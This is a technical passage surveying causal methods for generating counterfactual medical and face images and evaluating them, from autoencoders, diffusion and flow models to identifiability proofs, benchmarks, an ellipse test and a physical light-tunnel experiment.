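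Flows can model images too, but every function in the chain then has to work on as many numbers as the image has pixels, which takes a great deal of computing. Pawlowski and colleagues used a variational autoencoder instead, and gave the attributes to both its encoder and its decoder. The image's noise term has two parts. One is the latent code z, which holds the large-scale structure that the attributes do not explain. The other is a residual u for each pixel, which holds whatever the decoder fails to reproduce. If μ is the decoder's output and σ a scale factor,

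x = μ(z, pa) + σu

To abduct the noise, the encoder supplies z, and subtracting the decoded image from the real one gives the residual. The flows then work out the new attributes pa*, and the decoder combines them with the old z. Pawlowski and colleagues kept σ constant, which reduces the whole calculation to

x* = x + [μ(z, pa*) − μ(z, pa)]

The counterfactual scan is the original scan plus the difference between two decoded images. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a ventricle has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder gives it 0.55 for the actual attributes and 0.20 for larger ventricles. The second value is lower because fluid is dark in these scans. The new brightness is 0.62 + 0.20 − 0.55 = 0.27. Autoencoders of this kind often produce blurry images, but here much of the blur cancels out. The residual, which is the original scan minus its decoded image, also preserves folds too fine for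 the decoder to reproduce. But the residual stays in place, so fine detail that should move with the tissue around it can fail to do so.

Pawlowski and colleagues trained such a model on scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, using a graph with age, sex, brain volume and ventricular volume. Raising age shrank the brain and slightly enlarged the ventricles, while changing ventricular volume affected the image much more locally. The cortical folds stayed recognisable throughout. They could judge these images only by whether they looked plausible, but suggested that the effect of age could be checked approximately against a second scan of the same person taken a few years later.

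They ran a stricter test on handwritten digits, which they generated by a known rule that makes thicker strokes brighter. This let them compute the true counterfactual for a stroke thicker by two units. The model with the correct graph had a mean pixel error of 17.6. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness thickened the stroke but did not change its brightness, and had an error of 31.8. A model whose image depended on neither attribute had an error of 41.6. Yet the model without the arrow fitted the data better than the correct one, with a lower bound on the log-probability of about −5,527 against −5,693, so choosing between these two by fit would have given the worse counterfactuals.

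### What later generators changed

Later work kept the flows or similar equations for the attributes and replaced the image generator. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out that the 2020 autoencoder worked at low resolution and produced poor images from random noise. They replaced it with a hierarchical autoencoder, which has many layers of latent codes. The best networks of this type learn the distribution of their codes from data. If that distribution depended on the attributes, the codes could not be part of the noise term, which by definition has no causes in the model. They therefore keep the distribution independent of the attributes and add the attributes separately at each layer of the decoder.

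In an alternative design, the codes depend on the attributes. This makes the codes a mediator, meaning that brain volume affects the image through them. Because the codes change when brain volume does, abduction has to recover the noise behind them instead of the codes themselves. The reason for this design is that when the distribution of the codes doesn't depend on the attributes, several codes can explain the same scan equally well, and each may lead to a different counterfactual. Theoretical results on autoencoders suggest that conditioning on the attributes reduces this ambiguity.

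*Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022) used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Its method, Diff-SCM, performs abduction by running a deterministic version of these steps in reverse, from the image to the noise map that would regenerate it. For prediction, it denoises this map while a classifier pushes each step towards the requested class. Diff-SCM reconstructs the original image if there is no push, but keeps little of it if the push is strong. On handwritten digits, a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 3 worked best.

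Diff-SCM's experiments involved only two variables, a class and an image. Sanchez and Tsaftaris warn that in a larger graph, an ordinary classifier would also pick up other attributes correlated with the class. Guiding the image with it would then change those attributes too, as if the intervention had not cut the class off from its causes.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several attributes, discrete or continuous. It distinguishes three kinds of abduction. Spatial abduction recovers the noise map while the network receives the image's actual attributes. The map mainly records low-level structure, so denoising can make a face look more like another person's. Semantic abduction adds an encoder whose summary of the image stays fixed through every step. Dynamic abduction also adjusts an extra input at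 each step to keep the new image's path close to the original's, which better preserves backgrounds and hairstyles.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on general pictures, without changing its weights. Separate equations compute each attribute from its causes plus noise, and a smaller network, the adapter, feeds the resulting values into the frozen model. A text prompt cannot specify a ventricular volume precisely, so the method attaches each number to a learned word-like token. A penalty during training keeps the tokens for different attributes distinct. Abduction again runs the generator backwards. Compared with earlier methods, *Causal-Adapter* reports up to 50% less error in the requested attributes on brain scans, and 86% less distortion of faces when nothing should change.

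The methods differ in what they treat as the image's noise term, and hence in what they keep from the original:

| Method | Image generator | Noise term of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Pawlowski and colleagues | variational autoencoder | latent code and pixel residual |
| De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues | hierarchical autoencoder | many latent codes and pixel residual |
| Sanchez and Tsaftaris | diffusion model | noise map, recovered without the attributes |
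| Rasal and colleagues | diffusion model with an encoder | noise map, semantic code and an adjustable input per step |
| *Causal-Adapter* | frozen Stable Diffusion with an adapter | noise map, recovered with the attributes |

In the equation for the ventricles, U = −6 means that this person's ventricles are 6 cm³ smaller than expected. The quantities in the right-hand column can't be interpreted this way. Vishnubhatla and colleagues describe the recovered states as properties of the model, not of the images.

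### Tests without a true answer

A generated counterfactual brain scan can't be compared with a real one, because nobody can scan the same person on the same day with a different brain volume. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests a generator against properties that counterfactuals have in every SCM. It treats the whole procedure as a function f(x, pa, pa*), which takes an image, its actual attributes and the new attributes, and returns an image.

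Effectiveness means that the new image shows the requested attributes. To measure it, they train a separate network to estimate each attribute from an image and compare its estimate with the request. Composition means that asking for the attributes the image already has returns the same image. The measure is a distance d, which should be zero:

d(x, f(x, pa, pa))

Reversibility means that making a change and then undoing it also returns the original:

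d(x, f(f(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa))

This holds only if the image and its attributes determine the noise exactly, which is hard to establish for real data.

In a test on coloured digits, Monteiro and colleagues included a program that returns its input unchanged, f(x, pa, pa*) = x. Its distance is zero on both composition and reversibility, but its output had the correct digit only 10.5% of the time when the digit was supposed to change, about what chance would give with ten digits, and was off by 33% of the colour scale when the hue was supposed to change. They also tested an autoencoder without its encoder, which drew a random digit with the requested attributes. It got the digit right 97% of the time, but its composition distance was 19.0. With the encoder, accuracy was 98.7% and the distance was 6.0, but after ten rounds in which nothing should have changed, the distance had risen to 17.4,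 almost as high as for a random digit.

A method can score well on reversibility while barely changing the image. When Rasal and colleagues compared generators on handwritten digits, Diff-SCM had the best reversibility, but only 17% of its images showed the requested digit, compared with at least 97% for their own methods.

Many methods have a setting that trades effectiveness for preservation. Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical autoencoder with 42 latent variables to change whether a person in a photograph was smiling. They measured effectiveness with an F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses and is at best 1. When they kept all 42 variables from the original, effectiveness was 0.85 and the composition distance was 3.7. When they kept only eight, effectiveness rose to 0.93, but the composition distance rose to 20.9.

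For diffusion models, the corresponding setting is guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the attributes make at each denoising step. Rasal and colleagues found that semantic abduction without guidance reproduced a face almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.007. A guidance strength of 2 raised the error to 0.130. At that strength, semantic abduction added or removed glasses with an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for spatial abduction, but altered the picture much less. The LPIPS distance between the edited face and the same method's reconstruction of the unedited one was 0.096 for semantic abduction and 0.171 for spatial. LPIPS compares two images through the features of a trained network and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

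Sanchez and Tsaftaris proposed a test of minimality, meaning that the image should change no more than the request requires. They encode the images with a separate autoencoder and compute the distance D between the original and its counterfactual. They then compare D with the distances from the original to real images:

CLD = log(exp P(S_new ≤ D) + exp P(S_old ≥ D))

P(S_new ≤ D) is the share of real images in the requested class that are at least as close to the original as the counterfactual. It is high when the change is too large. P(S_old ≥ D) is the share of real images in the original class that are at least as far away, and it is high when the change is too small. The best possible score is log 2, about 0.69. A program that returns its input unchanged has D = 0, which makes the shares 0 and 1 and the score 1.31. Minimality therefore penalises doing nothing, unlike composition and reversibility.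 On handwritten digits, Sanchez and Tsaftaris report 1.08 for Diff-SCM, and 1.19 and 1.25 for two older methods.

A model with the wrong causal graph can pass all these tests. Composition, effectiveness and reversibility hold in every SCM of this kind, including one with its arrows reversed. In the example above, the effectiveness test checks whether the ventricles in the new scan measure 50, not whether 50 is correct. The networks that estimate the attributes can also be wrong. When Monteiro and colleagues trained such a network on digits whose colour was strongly correlated with the digit, its accuracy on uncorrelated digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the training data to break the correlation raised it to 96.7%, but resampling works only if the data contain some examples of each combination.

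### The 2024 benchmark

By 2024 researchers had tested their generators on different data with different measures. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) used the same tests to compare plain autoencoders, hierarchical autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs) on digits, faces and brain scans. A GAN learns to generate images by trying to fool a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. The main comparison didn't include a diffusion model because nobody had yet combined one with a graph this complex, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

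The brain scans came from ADNI, a public study of Alzheimer's disease. Melistas and colleagues trained on 10,780 slices from 180 people and tested on 2,240 slices from 38 others. In their graph, the direct causes of the image are brain volume, ventricular volume and slice position. They left reversibility out because some interventions cannot be undone exactly. Lower numbers are better in every row except slice position, and the errors in volume are in rescaled units.

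| Brain scans (ADNI) | Plain autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition: pixel distance, 1 round | 18.9 | 3.4 | 24.3 |
| Composition: pixel distance, 10 rounds | 30.3 | 7.5 | 32.8 |
| Error in brain volume after changing it | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Error in ventricular volume after changing it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| F1 for slice position after changing it | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
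| Distance from the distribution of real scans (FID) | 278 | 75 | 114 |
| Minimality (weighted version of CLD) | 0.352 | 0.347 | 0.353 |

The hierarchical autoencoder clearly produced the best scans. In one example where the ventricles should have become smaller, it shrank them, while the plain autoencoder left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them. The GAN's scans were sharp but distorted the grey and white matter, which could mislead a doctor more than blur would. The three models' minimality scores hardly differed, although their images evidently did.

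On faces, the winning hierarchical autoencoder at first produced counterfactuals that did not reflect the requested attributes. Using a remedy from De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, Melistas and colleagues had to train it further with classifiers that penalised counterfactuals without the requested attribute. They then measured effectiveness with different classifiers, because using the same ones would have given the autoencoder an unfair advantage. Even with the further training, the method did not scale to faces of 256 by 256 pixels.

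### Editing a scan without running the generator backwards

Vishnubhatla and colleagues argue that abduction differs from inversion, which means running the generator backwards, although researchers who use diffusion methods usually describe inversion as abduction. Abduction relies on a stated causal model, and its answer is only as good as that model's assumptions. Inversion finds an internal state from which the generator reproduces the image. The two coincide if researchers trained the generator as the image equation of the causal model. If they used a frozen generator that someone else trained on general pictures, the recovered state is not guaranteed to contain what should stay the same about the person, so they have to test whether inversion helps.

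To find out, they compared inversion with FlowEdit, a method from ordinary image editing that skips it. Both work with generators that learn a velocity, the direction in which to move at each point on a straight path between an image and random noise. Inversion follows the velocities from the scan to noise under the old attributes, and back to a scan under the new ones. FlowEdit starts from the scan itself. At each step it adds random noise, computes the velocity once under the new attributes and once under the old, and moves the image by the difference, averaged over several draws of noise:

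step = average of [V(new attributes) − V(old attributes)]

If the old and new attributes are the same, the difference is zero and the image does not change. FlowEdit therefore satisfies composition by construction. Inversion satisfies it only approximately, because small errors accumulate as the image is converted to noise and back.

In both cases, the causal model still supplies the new attributes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the causal graph has arrows from age and sex to beard and baldness. Vishnubhatla and colleagues flipped each attribute in turn for 19,962 test images. Both methods below used the same frozen version of Stable Diffusion. Effectiveness is an F1 score, and distance is LPIPS from the original photograph.

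| Attribute flipped | Effectiveness, inversion | Effectiveness, FlowEdit | Distance, inversion | Distance, FlowEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For age and sex, FlowEdit was about as effective as inversion and stayed far closer to the original. It largely failed on beards and failed almost completely on baldness. Vishnubhatla and colleagues attribute the failure on baldness to the rarity of bald people in the generator's training data. FlowEdit's distance from the original on baldness was small only because the photographs had barely changed, and the researchers exclude it from their ranking. Causal-Adapter, which trains an adapter for the task, preserved the original less well than FlowEdit but better than inversion, with distances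 from 0.119 to 0.246, and scored above 0.4 on all four attributes.

Scores like these are hard to compare between papers. When changing age, the hierarchical autoencoder had an F1 of 0.65 in the 2024 benchmark but 0.25 here, on the same face dataset.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues also trained a smaller generator from scratch and varied only the editing method. With equal computing per image, FlowEdit was now more effective than inversion on all four attributes and stayed closer to the original on three, so the ranking of the methods depends on the generator. But the smaller generator often produced similar faces for different people. Neither measure detected this, because each face had the requested attribute and was about as far from the original as a genuine edit would be. Missing this fault is a serious gap in the tests, since a counterfactual is supposed to concern one particular person.

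On ADNI scans, they set the target ventricular volume to the 95th percentile for 91 people, at three slice levels each. Inversion enlarged the ventricles by 41 cm³ on average, 82% of the requested change, while the inversion-free method enlarged them by 24 cm³, or 47%. Inversion also altered the scans more, with a median distance of 0.149 compared with 0.062. It produced unstable results for 15 of the 273 images, while the inversion-free method produced none.

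The two methods differed most when they had to make the change and then undo it. The inversion-free method ended at a distance of 0.047 from the original, and inversion at 0.435. Part of this gap may be because the inversion-free method had a smaller change to undo, and a program that did nothing would have scored zero. But inversion's restored scans were about three times as far from the originals as its typical edited scan, so trying to undo the change did further damage. Vishnubhatla and colleagues conclude that inversion suits cases where the full size of the change matters, while the inversion-free method suits cases where the rest of the anatomy must stay intact.

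This experiment tested only the last step of the procedure. Ventricular volume affects nothing in the graph except the image, so the experiment used none of the arrows between attributes. Changing brain volume would also have required the equation for ventricular volume. If that equation had wrongly given 62 instead of 50, a more accurate image editor would still have drawn ventricles of the wrong size.

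## Two tests with known answers: ellipses and an optical experiment

The tests on brain scans could not show whether a person's ventricles would have measured 50 cm³ or 62 cm³. Researchers have approached this problem by proving which assumptions leave only one possible answer, and by trying their methods on artificial or tightly controlled systems where they know the answer in advance.

### When the data fix the answer

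A counterfactual query is identifiable if every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer to it. Formally, let P(M) be the distribution of observed data that a model M produces, and Q(M) its answer to the query. Q is identifiable within a class of SCMs if, for any two members M₁ and M₂,

P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example with faces in which this fails. In an invented population, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Age affects hair colour, and no hidden factor affects both. How likely is it that a young man without grey hair would have had grey hair if he had been old?

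The two percentages do not determine this. Each person has a hair colour when young and a hair colour when old, but a photograph shows only one of them. The table gives three ways of pairing these colours across 100 people. The first two rows correspond to models that Pan and Bareinboim constructed, and the third is the opposite extreme from the second.

| | Grey at both ages | Grey only when young | Grey only when old | Never grey | Answer |
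|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two colours are unrelated | 8 | 12 | 32 | 48 | 32 of 80, or 40% |
| Nobody loses grey hair with age | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 of 80, or 25% |
| Everyone who is grey when young loses it | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 of 80, or 50% |

In every row, 20 people are grey when young and 40 when old, so all three models fit the same photographs. Even an experiment that could assign people an age at random would give 20% and 40% under all three models.

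Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, information from one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never determines the answers at a higher level. Observations do not determine the effects of interventions, and observations and experiments together do not determine counterfactuals. Exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

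Further assumptions narrow the range. With the causal graph, the answer for the young man lies between 25% and 50%. Without the graph, it could also be 0%, because a hidden factor might cause both youth and hair colour, and making him older would then not change his hair.

Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and their labels almost never determine an image counterfactual, and that adding the correct causal graph is still not enough. One reason is the uncertainty in the table, and another is that images contain unlabelled features. Suppose half of all people smile in photographs, whatever their age. In one model, each person smiles if a coin lands heads. In another, young people smile on heads and old people smile on tails. The two models produce the same photographs, but making a young person old never changes the smile in the first model and always changes it in the second. The graph permits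 both models because it has an arrow from age to the image, and the smile is part of the image.

Pan and Bareinboim therefore aim for answers within bounds. The user lists the features they care about, and the generator has to fit the data and keep the probabilities for those features within the range that the data and graph allow. If the list contains only sex and age, this range is a single point, because the graph has no arrow from age to sex and so every man must remain a man. If the list also includes hair, generators that gave grey hair to 30% or to 45% of the young men without it would both pass. Features not on the list can change in any way. The bounds are a guarantee, but a weak one for anyone who wants to know what a particular person would have looked like.

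### Ranks in one dimension, rotations in several

To get a single answer, researchers have to restrict the equations as well as the graph. For example, if nobody loses grey hair with age, only the 25% in the second row remains possible. The corresponding assumption for a continuous variable is monotonicity, which means that the outcome must always rise with the noise, or always fall, whatever the values of the causes. The ventricle equation also needed this assumption.

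Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study bijective equations, in which each noise value produces a different outcome for given causes, so abduction returns a single noise value. They prove that counterfactuals are identifiable for a one-dimensional variable if its noise is independent of its causes and its equation is also monotone.

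The proof uses ranks. Suppose a person's outcome is higher than that of 80% of people with the same causes. If the equation increases with the noise, their noise value is also at the 80th percentile. Changing the causes does not change the noise, so the new outcome must be at the 80th percentile among people with the new causes:

x* = F⁻¹(F(x | pa) | pa*)

Here F(x | pa) is the share of people with causes pa whose outcome is at most x, and F⁻¹ converts a share back into an outcome. Both can be estimated from data, so all monotone models that fit the data give the same counterfactuals.

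*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) illustrates this with an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1 when its cause is absent (t = 0) and between 1 and 2 when it is present (t = 1). The noise u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If someone with t = 0 had an outcome of 0.8, what would their outcome have been with t = 1?

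| Equation | Noise | Outcome at t = 1 | Percentile before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + u | 0.8 | 1.8 | 80th, 80th |
| t + 1 − u | 0.2 | 1.8 | 80th, 80th |
| u if t = 0, 2 − u if t = 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 80th, 20th |

All three equations fit the data. The first two imply different noise but the same counterfactual, because each runs in the same direction at both values of t. The third changes direction, like the ventricle equation that gave 62.

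Whether ranks stay the same depends on the subject. In medicine, the assumption would be wrong if a treatment helped some patients and harmed others. It is easier to defend for the video-streaming problem that Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues used as a test. A streaming program chooses the quality of each few-second piece of video, and the choice affects the download speed. The hidden noise is the capacity of the network connection, and more capacity means a faster download at any quality. They estimated how fast each piece would have downloaded at another quality and compared the estimates with true answers computed by a simulator. When the training data included only randomly chosen qualities, their squared error was 4.1% of the error of a standard simulator, which assumes that quality has no effect on speed. It was about 10% when the program had chosen the quality in response to network conditions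 and they had to correct for this.

An image is a long list of numbers, and for lists invertibility leaves many more possibilities open. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman, 2023) gives a general counterexample that works by rotating the noise. Suppose two numbers describe the sizes of a person's nose and ears, measured from the average for young people. Each number has its own independent noise, drawn from the same bell curve, and ageing adds 2 to both. A young person at (1, 0) has a larger nose than average and average ears. If they had been old, they would have been at (3, 2), still with a large nose for their age.

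Suppose the true equation for old people first rotates the pair of noise values by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The same person would then have been at (2, 3), with relatively large ears. Both equations are invertible, and because the cloud of noise values is round, they produce the same population of old people. Other angles would put the person elsewhere on a circle around (2, 2). In one dimension, the only continuous and invertible way to rearrange the noise without changing its distribution is to reverse it, and monotonicity rules that out. With thousands of pixels, there are infinitely many rotations to rule out.

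### Drawing an ellipse from one point

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues devised a test in which the noise has two dimensions and the right answer is known. The model sees one point of an ellipse and the angle that produced it, and has to draw the rest. The noise consists of the two numbers that fix the ellipse's shape, the angle is the cause and the point's coordinates are the outcome. In the version that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe, the equations are

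x₁ = u₁(2 + sin a) and x₂ = u₂(2 + cos a)

where a is the angle. If the point at a = 0 is (2, 6), the noise must be u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, so the point at 90 degrees would have been (3, 4). Each remaining point is the answer to another counterfactual question. The model has to answer them without knowing the equations, from many single points on different ellipses.

In the original test, a third variable, z, influenced both the angle and the shape of the ellipse. A generator that ignored this causal structure had an average error of 6,607%, while Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' model had an error of 1%. They assumed that shape and angle are independent among cases with the same z, and otherwise required only that the model be invertible.

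They prove that invertibility is enough if the distribution of the noise varies sufficiently with z. A rotation can leave a round cloud of noise values unchanged, but it would visibly alter clouds of other shapes. For noise with d dimensions, z must have at least d + 1 values at which the clouds differ sufficiently. An ellipse has two noise dimensions, so it needs three values. An image with 10,000 noise dimensions would need 10,001, and someone would have to find a measured variable that meets the condition.

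The harder version randomises the angle, so shape and angle are independent without reference to z and the problem is Markovian. Randomisation is normally the best protection against hidden common causes, but it does not protect against rotations of the noise. The earlier model's error in this setting was 607%.

### Choosing the cheapest transport

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues rule out rotations with a condition from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Imagine each noise value as a grain of sand, and the outcomes for given causes as the pile that the sand has to form. The cost of moving a grain is the squared distance it travels. By a theorem that the mathematician Yann Brenier published in 1991, there is, under fairly general conditions, exactly one cheapest way to do this. The map T that describes it is the gradient of a convex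 function, meaning that it always points in the direction in which some bowl-shaped function rises fastest. It also satisfies

⟨T(u) − T(v), u − v⟩ ≥ 0

for any two noise values u and v. The brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two arrows point in broadly the same direction. In one dimension, this says that a larger noise value never gives a smaller outcome, so the condition is a many-dimensional form of monotonicity. The inequality alone would still allow a rotation of up to 90 degrees. The requirement of lowest cost excludes it, because turning a round cloud moves every grain without changing the pile. For the noses and ears, the cheapest map simply adds 2 to both numbers and gives (3, 2).

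The theorem that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove uses this map as the causal equation. For each setting of the causes, the cheapest map carries the noise to the outcomes. Running it backwards under the actual causes and forwards under the new ones then gives a unique counterfactual. The theorem requires:

- a known causal graph without hidden common causes
- noise with as many dimensions as the outcome
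- a fixed noise distribution, which they take to be uniform on a cube
- outcomes whose probability density is neither zero nor infinite anywhere within a bounded region without dents or holes.

Real images are unlikely to meet the last condition exactly, because most combinations of pixel values do not form a picture of anything. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest smoothing the distribution by adding slight noise to the data, and note that weaker conditions are often enough in practice.

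They regard the choice of noise distribution as essentially arbitrary, because an invertible map can always convert one choice into another. The choice is harmless in one dimension, where ranks do not depend on it, but in several dimensions it can affect the answer. For example, suppose an intervention turns a bell-curve cloud, twice as wide as it is high, by 45 degrees. With round noise, the maps with the lowest transport cost send the point (2, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). With noise shaped like the original cloud, they send it to about (1.55, 0.66). The answer is therefore unique only once someone has chosen the noise distribution and the transport cost, and the data cannot show whether those choices match the real process.

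To find the map in practice, they train a flow that learns velocities, like the generators FlowEdit works with. Ordinary training pairs noise and data points at random. A common refinement takes a batch of each and looks for the pairing, or coupling, with the lowest total cost. But if the batch mixes angles, a given noise value tends to be paired with points from particular angles, so the noise depends on the angle, which contradicts the causal model. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead compute the coupling separately for each angle, using batches of points that share that angle.

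| Ellipse test | Model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| z affects shape and angle | generator that ignores the causal structure | 6,607% |
| z affects shape and angle | invertible model that uses z | 1% |
| Angle randomised | earlier invertible model | 607% |
| Angle randomised | plain flow, random pairing | 2.30% |
| Angle randomised | flow, coupling across angles | 47.0% |
| Angle randomised | flow, coupling at a fixed angle | 0.76% |

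The coupling at a fixed angle gave the lowest error, as the theorem predicts. But the plain flow, which the theorem doesn't cover, had an error of only 2.3%, so most of the improvement over the earlier model did not depend on the coupling. The coupling made a larger difference when the researchers ran the flow in only two steps, reducing the error from 33.6% to 1.06%. It also helped when the noise formed several clusters, reducing the error from 7.69% to 2.03%.

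The ellipse test satisfies the method's central assumption. At any angle, the true equations multiply the two noise values by positive numbers between 1 and 3, and this kind of stretching is itself an optimal transport map. The test therefore shows that the method works when the assumption holds, but it cannot show that the assumption holds for faces or scans.

They give a rare chance to check the usual tests for image counterfactuals against the truth. The coupling across angles, whose answers were 47% off, did reasonably well on composition and reversibility. Its composition error was 0.063, compared with 0.032 for the correct coupling, and its reversibility error was 0.346, compared with 0.056. The model was still invertible, so it could undo its own changes even though they were wrong.

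### From ellipses to chest X-rays

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues then trained their flow on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public dataset. They used scans of 62,336 people who were either healthy or had a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In their graph, age affects disease, and sex, race, age and disease all affect the image. Because age is continuous, they computed the coupling for groups of patients with similar ages.

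To measure effectiveness, they compared how accurately a separate network predicted each attribute from the generated scans and from real ones. The table gives the difference in years for age and in percentage points of AUC for the other attributes, and zero is best. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Each cell lists the result for the 2023 hierarchical autoencoder after its extra training with classifiers, then the result for the new flow.

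| Attribute changed | Sex | Race | Age (years) | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.37 / 0.17 | 11.44 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.33 | 2.49 / 0.02 |
| Race | 0.07 / 0.18 | 8.64 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.39 | 7.01 / 0.31 |
| Age | 0.07 / 0.19 | 14.64 / 1.20 | 0.45 / 0.84 | 2.81 / 0.35 |
| Disease | 0.07 / 0.07 | 16.04 / 0.63 | 0.37 / 0.44 | 3.79 / 2.28 |
| One at random | 0.17 / 0.15 | 12.54 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.64 |

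The flow was far better on race and usually better on disease, without extra training with classifiers. It was worse on age in every row. A gentler form of the extra training, published in 2024, had already reduced the autoencoder's race figures to between 1.5 and 3.4 points, so the flow's lead over the best earlier method is smaller than it appears in the table.

The coupling had mixed effects. When the researchers changed race, the network detected the requested race with an AUC of 95.3% with the coupling and 93.1% without it. When they changed disease, the figures were 92.1% with it and 93.0% without. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the data may contain hidden common causes, which would violate the theorem's assumptions, or that batches of 64 images were too small to find the optimal pairing. Reversibility depended heavily on how accurately they computed the flow. With 50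 steps, undoing a change left an average pixel error of 20.6, compared with 2.9 for the autoencoder. With 250 steps the error was 1.2, and with a method that adjusts the step size it was 0.5.

They warn that good scores on composition, effectiveness and reversibility are not evidence of causal validity. For the X-rays, that evidence would have to come from the graph and the assumptions about the equations, neither of which the experiment tested. The theorem also doesn't help anyone who wants to use an existing image generator because, as Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out, the transport condition has to be imposed during training and can't be added when editing an image.

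### Learning the factors without labels

Causal representation learning, which has to find the attributes without labels, has the same problem with rotations. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the true factors, even if the factors are independent. For any representation that separates them, infinitely many others fit the data equally well but mix all the factors in every coordinate.

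The portraits from the beginning of this reference show why. Age, A, and the noise in hair colour, U, were independent and followed the same bell curve. An encoder could find these two numbers, or it could find

(A + U)/√2 and (A − U)/√2

which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A suitable decoder could rebuild every portrait perfectly from either pair. But changing the first number of the second pair would alter age and hair noise together, so an auditor who took it for age would get wrong answers.

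Extra information can rule out the mixed versions. Komanduri and colleagues classify methods by whether they need observations, data from interventions or counterfactual pairs. If a second set of portraits comes from a population in which only age has shifted, one coordinate shifts in the correct representation, but both shift in the mixed one. Data with one such intervention for each factor can therefore reveal the factors under suitable assumptions. Another approach looks for what several views of the same case, such as a photograph and a sensor reading, have in common. A third uses sequences over time and a record of which factor someone intervened on at each step. The proofs typically assume unlimited data and guarantee that the factors can be recovered only up to harmless differences such as order and scale.

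### The light tunnel

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data they generate to satisfy their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead tried three of them on a physical apparatus, a closed tunnel with a coloured light source at one end and a camera at the other. Between the light source and the camera are two rotatable polarisers, filters that together block more or less light depending on their relative angle. Sensors measure the light along the tunnel and the angles of the filters.

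A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. These are the factors to recover, and the researchers know their values for every image. The relationship between inputs and images is simple. The colours affect the pixels almost linearly, except where the image is overexposed, and the polarisers dim the light by a factor that follows a known law:

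brightness ∝ cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + a small constant

This depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filters' frames also reveal each angle separately. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could recover all five inputs from the images, so the images contained the necessary information. The experiment tested whether the methods could find it without those answers.

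Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator that produces similar images and sensor readings without noise. If a method succeeded on the simulated data but failed on the real data, the differences between the two would help explain the failure. In both cases, the researchers chose the causal links between the inputs, so the experiment tested how well the methods work with a real camera and sensors, not whether their assumptions about causes hold in nature.

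Contrastive CRL (Buchholz et al., 2023) assumes linear causal equations and needs one intervention on each factor. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 without an intervention and 10,000 for each of the five interventions. The average correlation between the recovered and true factors, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones. The recovered causal graph had 2 errors on the simulated images and an average of 7.6 on the real ones, which is high because five factors form only ten pairs. On the real images, five runs that differed only in their random starting values produced very different graphs.

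**Several views.** The multiview method of Yao and colleagues (2024) received the images, a set of light and current measurements, and the readings of the two angle sensors. It should recover whatever two views share. It recovered the colours from the images and the light measurements, even though different colours could produce similar measurements, which violates one of its assumptions. It failed to recover either polariser angle from the images and the corresponding angle sensor, which should have been easier because the sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle. The part of the model that processed the sensor reading recovered the angle, but the part that processed the image did not. Results on simulated data were similar.

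**Sequences over time.** CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) learns from sequences labelled at each step with the factor that someone changed. Each group of latent coordinates should predict its own factor with a score of 1 and the others with a score of 0. On the real data, the average score for the right factor was 0.09, and the highest score for a wrong one was 0.62. On the simulated data, these scores were 0.12 and 0.64. Gamella and colleagues left out a measure that the original paper used to choose between trained models, because it requires the true factors, which a real user would not have. CITRIS may have done worse as a result.

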